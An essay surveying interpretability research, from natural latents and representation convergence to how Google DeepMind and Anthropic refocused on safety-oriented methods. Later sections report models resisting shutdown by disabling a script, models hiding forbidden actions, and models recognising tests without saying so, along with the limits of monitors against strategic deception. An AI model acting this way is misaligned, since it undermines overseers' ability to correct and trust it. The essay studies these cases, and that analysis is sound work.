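Ordinary text is harder to study because nobody knows which hidden process generates it. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known one. While a language model wrote 400,000 short documents, he pushed its activations at each token along one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. The active direction changed to a neighbouring one about every 20 tokens. A small transformer trained on these documents tracked the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But a transformer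 that had seen the same eight directions in random order scored 0.41 on the same text, so most of the score came from recognising the active direction and very little from learning the ring order. The first transformer's average activations for the eight states are better evidence that it learned the ring, because they fitted the true order best out of 2,520 possible orders. This did not happen in the control networks.

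There is much less evidence from networks whose training data has no planted variable. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for groups of features that might encode beliefs, and only one group passed both a prediction test and an intervention test. The theory is therefore well supported when the data-generating process is known, but mostly untested otherwise. A good minimal model omits only details that make no difference, and nobody has shown that this is true of the toy processes.

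### Networks with equal outputs and different internals

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, 2025) compares pairs of networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull. Each network calculates the colour of a pixel from its position. One network in each pair had evolved on a website where visitors kept choosing the images they liked. The researchers trained the other by gradient descent to copy the finished image. In the evolved network, changing a single weight could alter a meaningful feature of the skull, such as how far its mouth opened. Similar changes in the trained network distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to meaningful features.

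Both networks give the right colour at every pixel, so a score based on their output can't distinguish them. This counts against explaining a network's internals by its training objective alone. It doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording, because their explanation also includes the learning rule, and the two networks came to produce the skull through very different processes.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) found something similar in belief states in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They trained transformers on five independent processes running at once, each with three hidden dimensions. A network could represent every combination of states in 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or keep five separate beliefs in 5 × 2 = 10. Both allow perfect prediction, so they score equally well on the training objective. The transformers used about 10 dimensions, even when they had room for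 all 242.

When the researchers made the processes depend on one another, separate beliefs became less accurate. The transformers still learned separate beliefs first and added dimensions only gradually. The bias toward separate beliefs must therefore come from the architecture or the learning rule. In this case the full recipe explains the representation, but the researchers had to run the experiment to find out which representation it would produce.

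Even the objective, architecture, learning rule and data together may not determine how a network behaves. McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen (2020) trained the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs shared all four and differed only in random choices such as the order of the examples. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 networks scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. But on questions such as whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0 to 66.2 per cent. The networks had learned different rules that fitted the training data about equally well but gave different answers on these new sentences.

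The objective explains why language models lean towards probable answers, and why a network that predicts well has to keep track of hidden states. These explanations still hold when the weights change a lot, which is a real form of autonomy. But they don't show how a particular network computes its answer, since networks can learn different procedures for the same task, such as modular addition. They also don't predict which of the 100 BERTs will confuse the doctor with the lawyer. The second gap is more serious for a safety researcher, because two models with the same training record could fail on different inputs.

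### How much of the difficulty comes from the data

If learned weights mostly reflect the world, the data set might determine how hard a network is to interpret. testingthewaters makes this claim in the title of a post, but the post argues for a narrower one, that an interpretability result depends on the texts researchers used to obtain it. Lillicrap and Kording provide the argument for the stronger claim. They expect networks to be simple where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps our gaze steady when we move our heads, and hopelessly complicated elsewhere.

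The belief-state experiments partly support them. Similar small transformers need two dimensions for Mess3 and ten for the five combined processes, and in each case the data determine the geometry of the internal representations.

But the data can't fully account for how hard a network is to read, since Cammarata's image classifier became readable when it was retrained on the same images with a newer architecture. A complete explanation of a network has to include everything it learned from its data, which sets a minimum length. Architecture and training determine how much longer the explanation has to be. The minimum is short for the skull, which is one simple picture, but the network that gradient descent produced is still hard to read.

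## Convergent representations and natural abstractions

If data shape what a network represents, networks that learn about the same world might end up with similar concepts. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a strong version of this idea, the natural abstraction hypothesis, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He holds that most physical systems have short summaries containing all the information that matters far away from them, that these summaries are the concepts people use every day, and that many kinds of minds will learn approximately the same ones.

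A gear, for example, contains a huge number of atoms, but the rest of the gearbox depends only on its angle of rotation. Wentworth thinks such summaries are common partly because of chaos. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, small uncertainties about their positions grow until we can predict only what never changes, such as the total energy and the number of balls. The hypothesis matters for alignment because people care about things like trees and other people, not about arrangements of particles. It would be much easier to tell an AI system what we want if it already had those concepts.

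It is easy to confuse three claims here:

- The world has good summaries.
- Learners find these summaries.
- The summaries appear inside a network as identifiable parts, such as neurons or directions.

A network could fail to learn excellent summaries of the world, or it could contain the information in a summary without storing it in any part a researcher could identify. Only the claim that identifiable parts of a network store these summaries would help to single out a level of description inside it. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a critical review of Wentworth's research, also separates the hypothesis that many minds learn similar abstractions from his mathematical account of what those abstractions are.

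### Two batches of coin throws

The mathematical account has since developed into a theorem about natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) state the theorem in *Natural Latents* for two agents who model the same observations. A latent is a variable that a model uses but nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin.

Suppose someone throws a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times. Call the first thousand throws X₁ and the second thousand X₂. Mostly heads in X₁ is a reason to expect mostly heads in X₂, but only because the same coin produced both. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

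- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Temperature comes close to meeting both conditions in a gas at equilibrium. We can work out the temperature from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one chunk gives us almost no further information about those in a distant one.

The central result is that if M satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, then M determines R. When M is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so the value of R computed from X₁ is independent of the value computed from X₂. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies. So R has a single value for each value of M.

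The theorem also allows for error:

uncertainty about R given M ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Here ε_med measures how far X₁ and X₂ are from independence given M, and ε_red is the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing only one batch, both in bits. Wentworth and Lorell take M to be the coin's bias, with every bias equally likely at the start, and R to be whether the first batch contains more heads than tails. The batches are independent given the bias, so ε_med is 0. After seeing only the second batch, the average uncertainty about the first batch's majority is 0.058 bits, nearly all of it from coins that are almost fair. The uncertainty about the majority given the bias is therefore at most about 0.12 bits.

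Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a model of the two batches. They assign the same probability to every outcome, agree on how to divide the throws into batches, and each use a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" holds because Bob could use the whole record of X₁ as his latent, or the whole record of X₂, so Alice's latent must be a function of each batch separately, which is the redundancy condition. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other, so Alice and Bob have the same concept even if they label its values differently.

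The coin also shows how hard the conditions are to meet. The exact bias satisfies mediation but not redundancy, because a thousand throws of a roughly fair coin give its bias only to within about 0.016. The majority nearly satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because 900 heads and 510 heads are both majorities but lead to very different forecasts. Rounding the bias down to the nearest tenth is a compromise, in which one batch leaves about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the rounded value and the two batches still share more than half a bit of information that the rounded value doesn't account for. Finer rounding improves mediation but worsens redundancy. More throws allow finer rounding but don't remove this trade-off. They do make the errors small relative to the information the batches share, which is about 4 bits when each has a thousand throws and about 9 when each has a million.

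### What learners have to share

The theorem defines "good summary" precisely, and examples like temperature support the claim that such summaries exist, but the theorem doesn't show how common they are. Suppose two weather stations agree about rain on nine days out of ten, and every combination of readings sometimes occurs. The readings are clearly related, but only a constant can be determined with certainty from each station's reading alone, so there is no exact natural latent.

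The theorem supports the claim about learners only if they satisfy the assumptions made about Alice and Bob. A network that predicts less well than a person, or divides its observations differently, might have no equivalent of the person's concept. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Bob may never carry it out. If he memorises the thousand throws in X₁, he hasn't formed the concept of a bias, even though a nearly complete estimate of the bias can be calculated from what he knows.

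Wentworth and Lorell give two reasons why learners would go further. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system that has to pass its predictions through a narrow channel should tend to represent it. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that has to cope with missing or unreliable inputs should tend to track it. Both are plausible intuitions about what training favours, but the theorem doesn't prove them.

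Human cultures provide some evidence both for and against convergence. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, one reader describes traditional Polynesian navigators, who sail from one island to another by picturing a third island and tracking its position against the stars. Western anthropologists struggled to understand this method, and some thought the third island was an emergency refuge, even though it was sometimes imaginary. The navigators had just as much trouble with Western charts. Sailors can find their position with either method, and it is possible to translate between the two, but working out how took a lot of effort.

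Another reader distinguishes useful abstractions from unique ones. Sciences succeed with a few variables, which shows that useful abstractions exist, but competing schools within a science suggest that they are often not unique. Someone replying in the same thread concedes that people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and that other people may have many finer ones. The reply claims only that natural abstractions are discrete, so two people can't have concepts of snow that are almost but not quite the same. If that is right, a few examples are enough to identify which concept someone means, which would explain how children learn words so quickly. There would still be several concepts of snow at different resolutions.

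### Comparing networks by their neighbours

Simon and colleagues say that a theory of deep learning should explain universal phenomena, including representations shared across models. The best-known evidence for these shared representations comes from Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. Under this hypothesis, networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

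Huh and colleagues tested this on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. An image network turns each image into a list of numbers, and a language model does the same for each caption. For each image, they found the ten other images with the most similar lists, did the same for its caption, and counted how many of the ten images had captions among the ten captions. The average overlap is 13.5 per cent for one common pair of networks, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Huh and colleagues found that the overlap increased as language models got better.

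They also used centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items instead of only the nearest ones. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that CKA rises with a network's size even if the networks have nothing in common. If D_A and D_B are the effective numbers of dimensions of the two networks' activity (the participation ratio that neuroscientists use) and n is the number of items, the expected CKA after shuffling the captions is

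√(D_A D_B) / (n − 1)

With 1,024 items, this is about 0.10 when both networks have 100 dimensions and 0.39 when both have 400. Deeper networks get a further advantage because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, recomputing the best match each time, and counting only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between CKA and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

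In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues object that this comparison changes two things at once, because CKA covers all the items and also depends on exact distances. They instead compared minimum spanning trees, the shortest networks of links that connect all the items. The trees became more similar as models improved, so they concluded that relations between items converge globally as well as locally. Distances converged much less. When shared links were weighted by how closely their distances matched, with a 1 per cent mismatch reducing a link's weight to about a third, only 5 or 6 per cent of the original agreement remained, and it grew more weakly with model size.

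However, a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that these links made up about 88 per cent of the links shared by the image and language models, so the trees add little to the evidence from neighbours. They also question whether global convergence disappeared. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, CKA still tended to increase with model size after the correction for chance.

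The trends also depend on a seemingly minor step, clipping extreme activations before comparing networks. Huh and colleagues did this, but when Shi and colleagues left it out for one family of language models, larger models became less similar to image networks by both CKA and neighbour overlap. Each family also has only a few model sizes. It would be unwise to rely on any of these trends until they hold up under reasonable changes in method.

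### Agreement that fades at close range

With 1,024 items, the ten nearest are the nearest 1 per cent. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched for neighbours among up to 15 million items, where the ten nearest are far closer to the item being compared. The overlap between an image network and a language model fell from 13.5 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but it remained stable when they compared the nearest 1 per cent at every collection size. Pairs of image networks and pairs of text networks still had overlaps of 35 to 62 per cent in the larger collections.

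For example, in a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car may be any other car, for both networks. In a large one, it is probably a car photographed from the same angle for the image network, and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Both matches are better than before, but they no longer agree.

Shi and colleagues measured the effect more gradually, with collections of 256 to 16,384 images. For the median pair of each type, doubling the collection reduced the overlap of the ten nearest neighbours by roughly these amounts:

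| Networks compared | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Same language model, different random starts | 1 per cent |
| Two image networks | 14 per cent |
| Image network and language model | 33 per cent |
| Chance | 50 per cent |

Longer captions only partly close the gap between language and image networks. Koepke and colleagues described images in up to 500 words each, but agreement between the networks stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. Agreement was highest when they kept only the three strongest components of each network's activity, and it fell as they added finer ones. Each network ordered the finer components consistently, so they were not noise, but the two kinds of network organised these details differently.

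So networks trained on different modalities share broad categories, and networks trained on the same modality share much more. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this if only broad categories are natural, but shared training data could also explain it. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, usually to describe what other people would notice. Language models have probably been trained on many of the captions, and large collections of internet images and text overlap. Networks trained on such data might have similar representations because they learned human categories, whether or not other minds would find the same ones.

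Networks trained on something other than human culture would provide a better test. Shi and colleagues cite two comparisons of models that predict the forces between atoms. One found strong alignment between models when it averaged their representations over a whole structure. The other compared representations of single atoms and found almost no overlap between the models' sets of neighbours. The comparisons also used different data, so the level of description may not explain the different results, but here too the agreement may be limited to coarse properties.

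### Similar information in different parts

Neighbour overlap doesn't show which parts of a network carry the shared information. Rotating a network's activations leaves every distance between them unchanged but can spread a concept from one neuron across thousands. Two networks with 100 per cent overlap could therefore have no matching neurons.

Researchers who compared parts directly found some matches. Koepke and colleagues describe work by Dravid and colleagues, who found "Rosetta neurons" for similar visual concepts in image networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The evidence is weaker for learned features. Shi and colleagues cite studies in which sparse autoencoders with different random initializations shared only some of their dictionary entries. The entries that seldom reappeared still lay in subspaces that recurred, so the runs may have found the same region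 of activation space but divided it differently. Like the retrained transcoders, though, these autoencoders were all trained on activations from the same network.

Shi and colleagues show why the same task need not produce the same representation. Suppose a network represents an input by the numbers 1 and 2. Its last layer multiplies them by 3 and 4 and adds the results to get 11. Another network could make the first number ten times as large for every input and multiply it by 0.3 instead of 3. The two networks would always give the same output, but differences in the first number would count ten times as much in the second network when distances between representations are compared. Both networks would fit any data about the task equally well.

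The choice of representation comes from training. Shi and colleagues trained small linear networks to compress and reconstruct their inputs. Without a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs of runs passed a test for shared neighbours, regardless of the amount of data. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Ordinary image networks were less sensitive to the penalty, and all 96 pairs shared neighbours after training on 250,000 images even without it. But when the two networks in a pair had different training objectives, all 64 pairs failed a similar test. Both networks had learned from the same kind of images, so the structure of the world was not enough to make them agree.

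### One car neuron or many

The best case for identifiable parts comes from the image classifiers that Cammarata retrained with a newer architecture, in versions that differed 300-fold in size. Their neurons were broadly readable at every size. A small version has one neuron for many kinds of car, while a large one has separate neurons for particular kinds. Cammarata argues that a network with too little capacity learns coarser concepts rather than packing unrelated ones together.

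The large network may use the same abstraction as the small one at a finer resolution, or it may use a different abstraction. The abstraction is the same if the large network's neurons divide up what the small network's neuron covers, so that combining them recovers "car". If the large network had one neuron for vehicles seen from the front, including buses, and another for sports cars and motorcycles, there might be no combination of its neurons that matches the small network's category. The image network and the language model differed in roughly this way, since one grouped cars by angle and the other by make. Cammarata's description suggests that the large network's neurons do divide the small network's category. One could test this by using the large network's car neurons to predict the activation of the small network's car neuron on new images, including unusual ones such as toy cars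 and go-karts.

Natural latents help explain why both resolutions could be useful. Suppose X₁ is the front half of a car and X₂ is the back half. Either half shows that the object is a car, so "car" satisfies redundancy. But it fails mediation, because a low, sleek front makes a low, sleek back more likely even when we know the object is a car. The kind of car comes closer to satisfying mediation, but an ordinary-looking half may not reveal it. By the theorem, a variable that satisfies mediation must determine one that satisfies redundancy, so the kind of car determines that the object is a car. Neither variable has to be natural in the strict sense.

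This supports calling it one abstraction at several resolutions, at least as a description of the world. But the variables inside the small and large networks differ. If the later layers of the large network respond differently to vans and sports cars, then "car" alone can't predict what those layers will do, although it may have been enough in the small network. Researchers also get finer features when they choose a larger dictionary, but here the resolution depends on the size of the network. No single resolution would then be right for networks of all sizes, even if they had all learned about the same cars.

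### From the world to the network's parts

The strongest argument that autonomy carries over from the world to a network is based on efficiency. If cars behave alike in many respects, a network that uses this fact in many places can save capacity by computing "car" once and reusing the result. A neuron is a convenient place to store that result because of its nonlinearity. If this happens often, we should expect to find readable neurons in networks of every size, and matching neurons in networks with different architectures.

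As with belief states, the strongest argument against singling out one level is that good prediction requires certain information but not a particular way of storing it. The theorem about natural latents allows that information to be stored even as the raw observations. Depending on their training, networks with the same outputs can differ in how far apart they place inputs, and even in which inputs are neighbours. The evidence for matching neurons also comes mostly from image networks trained on pictures of things people chose to photograph.

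The argument against seems stronger for now, at least as a reply to anyone who infers a network's parts from the structure of the world. Autonomy in the world limits what a good predictor can ignore. This makes it likely that networks will share some information, especially about broad categories, but architecture and training largely determine whether a neuron, a direction or a more complicated combination carries it. The economy argument may still be right for many concepts. To find out, researchers would have to locate each concept in networks trained on separate data, then change it and check whether the networks' behaviour changes in the same way.

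## How two laboratories chose their levels of description

The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic used to aim for a complete account of how a network works, built up from its parts. Both now concentrate on safety problems where they can find out fairly soon whether a method helps. Their decisions show which descriptions experienced researchers found useful after trying several, though they don't directly test the laws of any level.

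### Networks as compiled programs

In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to reverse engineering a compiled program, which means working out what the program does from a long list of binary instructions for a processor. The weights correspond to the instructions, the activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature to a variable. A weight means little to someone who doesn't know what it connects, just as a line of code such as y = x + 5 means little without knowing what x and y stand for.

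Olah looks inside a network because it has far too many possible inputs to test. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. The weights are a much shorter description of how the network behaves on all of them. Olah expected the work to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large computer program, and warned against hoping for a short explanation.

The plan assumes that understanding builds upward from small parts. Olah thought researchers had to be able to split activations into pieces they could understand independently. They could then read each weight as a link between two pieces. This works only if the pieces keep the same meaning when combined and the number of important links stays manageable.

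### Why Google DeepMind changed course

In December 2025, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had given up complete reverse engineering as their main goal. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping for a readable description of any activation, and measured progress by how accurately a dictionary of a given sparsity reconstructed the activations. Perfect reconstruction would have been a great success, but it seemed unrealistic, and they couldn't say what reducing the error would let anyone do.

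The error also showed no sign of disappearing. Larger dictionaries kept revealing new concepts in what smaller ones had missed, so the error wasn't just interference. Self-repair was another problem. When experimenters remove one component of a network, others often compensate. If a component contributes 5 to a score and its backups supply 4 once it is gone, removing it lowers the score by only 1 and makes it look unimportant. Newer models also reason at length and use outside tools, so a single behaviour can extend over many runs of the network.

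The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for problems expected in future ones. In one task, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues to discover it. Sparse autoencoders had mixed results on these tasks. Google DeepMind had predicted that classifiers built from sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, which was mostly wrong. But the autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signals for whether a model can recall facts about a particular person or thing.

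Nanda and his colleagues suspect that networks have some legible structure, which explains the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They are willing to study the structure and either ignore the heuristics or just limit their effects. They would thus accept an effective theory whose error is whatever the heuristics contribute. They don't rule out complete reverse engineering eventually succeeding, but they want to judge it by the same tasks as other approaches.

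### One pair of prompts

Their main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. A team led by Jack Lindsey responded with a steering vector, a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts:

v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(prompt that doesn't)

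Subtracting a multiple of v from the model's activations h during the tests partly suppressed its awareness of being tested, and the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better.

Another possible reading of the 8 per cent is that the vector causes the behaviour it seems to reveal. The vector contains everything that differs between the two prompts, which might include concepts related to misalignment. Google DeepMind considers this unlikely here but worth checking for.

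Another investigation needed no access to activations. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down partway through. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once they stated in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, it always complied. But the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not apply to every model.

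Different tasks favoured different descriptions:

| Task | What worked |
|---|---|
| Suppressing a model's awareness of tests | A direction computed from one pair of prompts |
| Explaining resistance to shutdown | Written reasoning, then changes to the prompt |
| Getting a model to reveal secret knowledge | Writing the first words of its answer for it |
| Finding unexpected concepts | Sparse autoencoders |

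If usefulness is the standard, the best level depends on the task, so usefulness can't single out one level. Usefulness also depends on the resources a method requires. The researchers began with Gemini's written reasoning partly because methods that use activations required a lot of resources on such a large model. They stopped when that worked, so we don't know whether a description of the activations would have explained more.

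*The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) objects to this way of judging methods. Methods that look inside a network have overhead that competing methods often lack. The essay argues that the work that survives will be whatever outperforms the competitors, whether or not it helps anyone understand the network. The warning is fair, but a proxy task can also test understanding. For example, the claim that a single direction controls a model's refusals predicts that removing the direction will make the model answer harmful requests.

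### Anthropic's levels of abstraction

A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had mainly tried to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these interact. It now prefers research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with studies of model cognition at different levels of abstraction. Lindsey explains that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult.

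The two laboratories didn't reach this position independently. Google DeepMind used Lindsey's work as its main example, and Lindsey commented on a draft of its announcement. They still disagree somewhat about method. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end, but not especially helpful for guiding the research.

Some of Anthropic's reasons are new. Its models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time. Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of that thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its steps, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

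A model's written reasoning is also a level of description, whose variables are the steps the model writes down. These steps were enough to explain what Gemini 2.5 Pro did in one experiment, but may not be for a newer model that does more of its thinking without writing it down. An autonomous level would have to remain sufficient despite changes like this.

Anthropic's newer methods describe activations by the concepts they represent and leave out most of the mechanism. The Jacobian lens, for instance, estimates how small changes at an intermediate layer affect later activity, averages these estimates over many positions in text, and uses the average to read out concepts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve the lens by sorting activations into clusters, fitting each cluster separately, and largely discarding clusters that give poor readings. The improved lens is still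 a single linear map for each layer. Anthropic has also studied the function of emotion concepts in models and an internal "workspace" for thoughts that don't appear in the output.

The most ambitious of these methods describes activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model, one to turn an activation into a description and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

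Training doesn't directly reward the first copy for accurate descriptions. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code in which a sentence about the weather means that the model suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they confirmed their audit findings with independent methods. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* still questions the method, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given description, and the describing model may invent thoughts that aren't there. Lindsey reports that Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools of this kind in production, but doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

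### Starting from the top

Some critics had long argued that the original programme started at the wrong level of description. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) wrote that years of effort had failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and blamed a flawed foundational assumption. They regard networks as complex systems, which scientists should study from the top down, starting with large-scale patterns rather than small components. Meteorologists, for example, predict storms by tracking pressure systems rather than molecules.

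*The limited upside of interpretability* reaches a similar conclusion from the theory of computation. Some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning no calculation can predict their detailed behavior faster than running them. If an advanced AI system interacting with its surroundings is irreducible, detailed knowledge of its internals won't provide a shortcut. A coarse model might still make reliable predictions in unfamiliar conditions, but only about a limited range of questions. Similarly, we can predict that July will be warmer than January, but not the temperature on a particular day in July.

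The two laboratories' experience supports part of this argument, because researchers sometimes needed only a direction or a paragraph of written reasoning and did not have to decompose the whole network first. But meteorologists can leave out individual molecules because physicists can explain why the molecules' motions average out. There is no comparable explanation for networks, and their long tail of heuristics might not average out.

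### Failures too rare to see in tests

This matters most for failures that are rare and serious. If a monitor based on one direction catches all 1,000 lies in a test, it could still miss up to about 3 lies in every 1,000, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If a model behaves dangerously in one conversation in a million, testers need about three million conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A service with ten million conversations a day would have about ten such cases in that time.

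More tests help only if they resemble the failures researchers need to catch. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts but miss a model that deceives strategically. A top-down summary has the same weakness when researchers build it from common cases and the dangerous mechanism works differently.

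Nanda doesn't expect interpretability to solve this problem alone. According to *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give robust guarantees. Robert Wiblin, summarising the same interview, writes that detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time would still be valuable if other techniques filled the gaps.

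How well the techniques fill the gaps depends on whether they fail on different cases. Three checks that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous cases would together miss only 0.1 per cent if their failures were independent, but still 10 per cent if they all missed the same cases. All three could easily miss an unusual mechanism that doesn't involve the expected concepts.

### Useful, but not necessarily closed

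A successful steering vector shows that moving the activations along one direction changes a behaviour, but not that the direction is a closed description of that behaviour. Researchers could test whether it is by holding the position along the direction constant and varying the rest of the activations, but steering can succeed without this test. Similarly, engineers can control a room's temperature with a thermostat without knowing everything else that affects it, such as an open window.

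Ignoring lower levels can also hide what a method has done. Shone and Dunlap examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on questions about it, which looks like success if we consider only their answers. But evidence from the neurons suggested that most of the training methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it. The answers were a useful level for measuring how the models normally behaved, but not for judging whether the knowledge might return.

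### The case for continuing to decompose networks

Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* (2025) estimates that 100 to 200 people still work full time on the original goal, and classifies this work as aimed at the worst case.

Cammarata argues that the field gave up too early on studying networks' own parts. He distinguishes two research programmes that are both called mechanistic interpretability. One studies a network's own neurons and circuits, and AI agents can now run its experiments on a large scale. The other trains a second model to extract a list of hypothesised features. Google DeepMind's disappointment mostly concerned the second programme, so it is weak evidence against the first, especially now that many neurons look readable. But self-repair and long chains of reasoning make networks hard to understand in terms of neurons too.

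In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one critic doubts that Newton or Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years, so researchers who demand a plan for impact may avoid the most important questions. Nanda and his colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs. They disagree among themselves about how much of it there should be, but suspect that researchers already do too much because they enjoy it. Both sides could be right, since a field can pursue several approaches at once even if a single team has to choose.

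Decomposition, though, does not automatically catch the rare failures that top-down methods miss. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the disguised malware request, for example, consisted mostly of error terms just where the explanation was needed. A partial decomposition can leave out exactly the mechanism that matters, and nobody can yet guarantee a limit on the effect of what it leaves out. The error terms did at least show where the explanation was incomplete, which a steering vector does not do.
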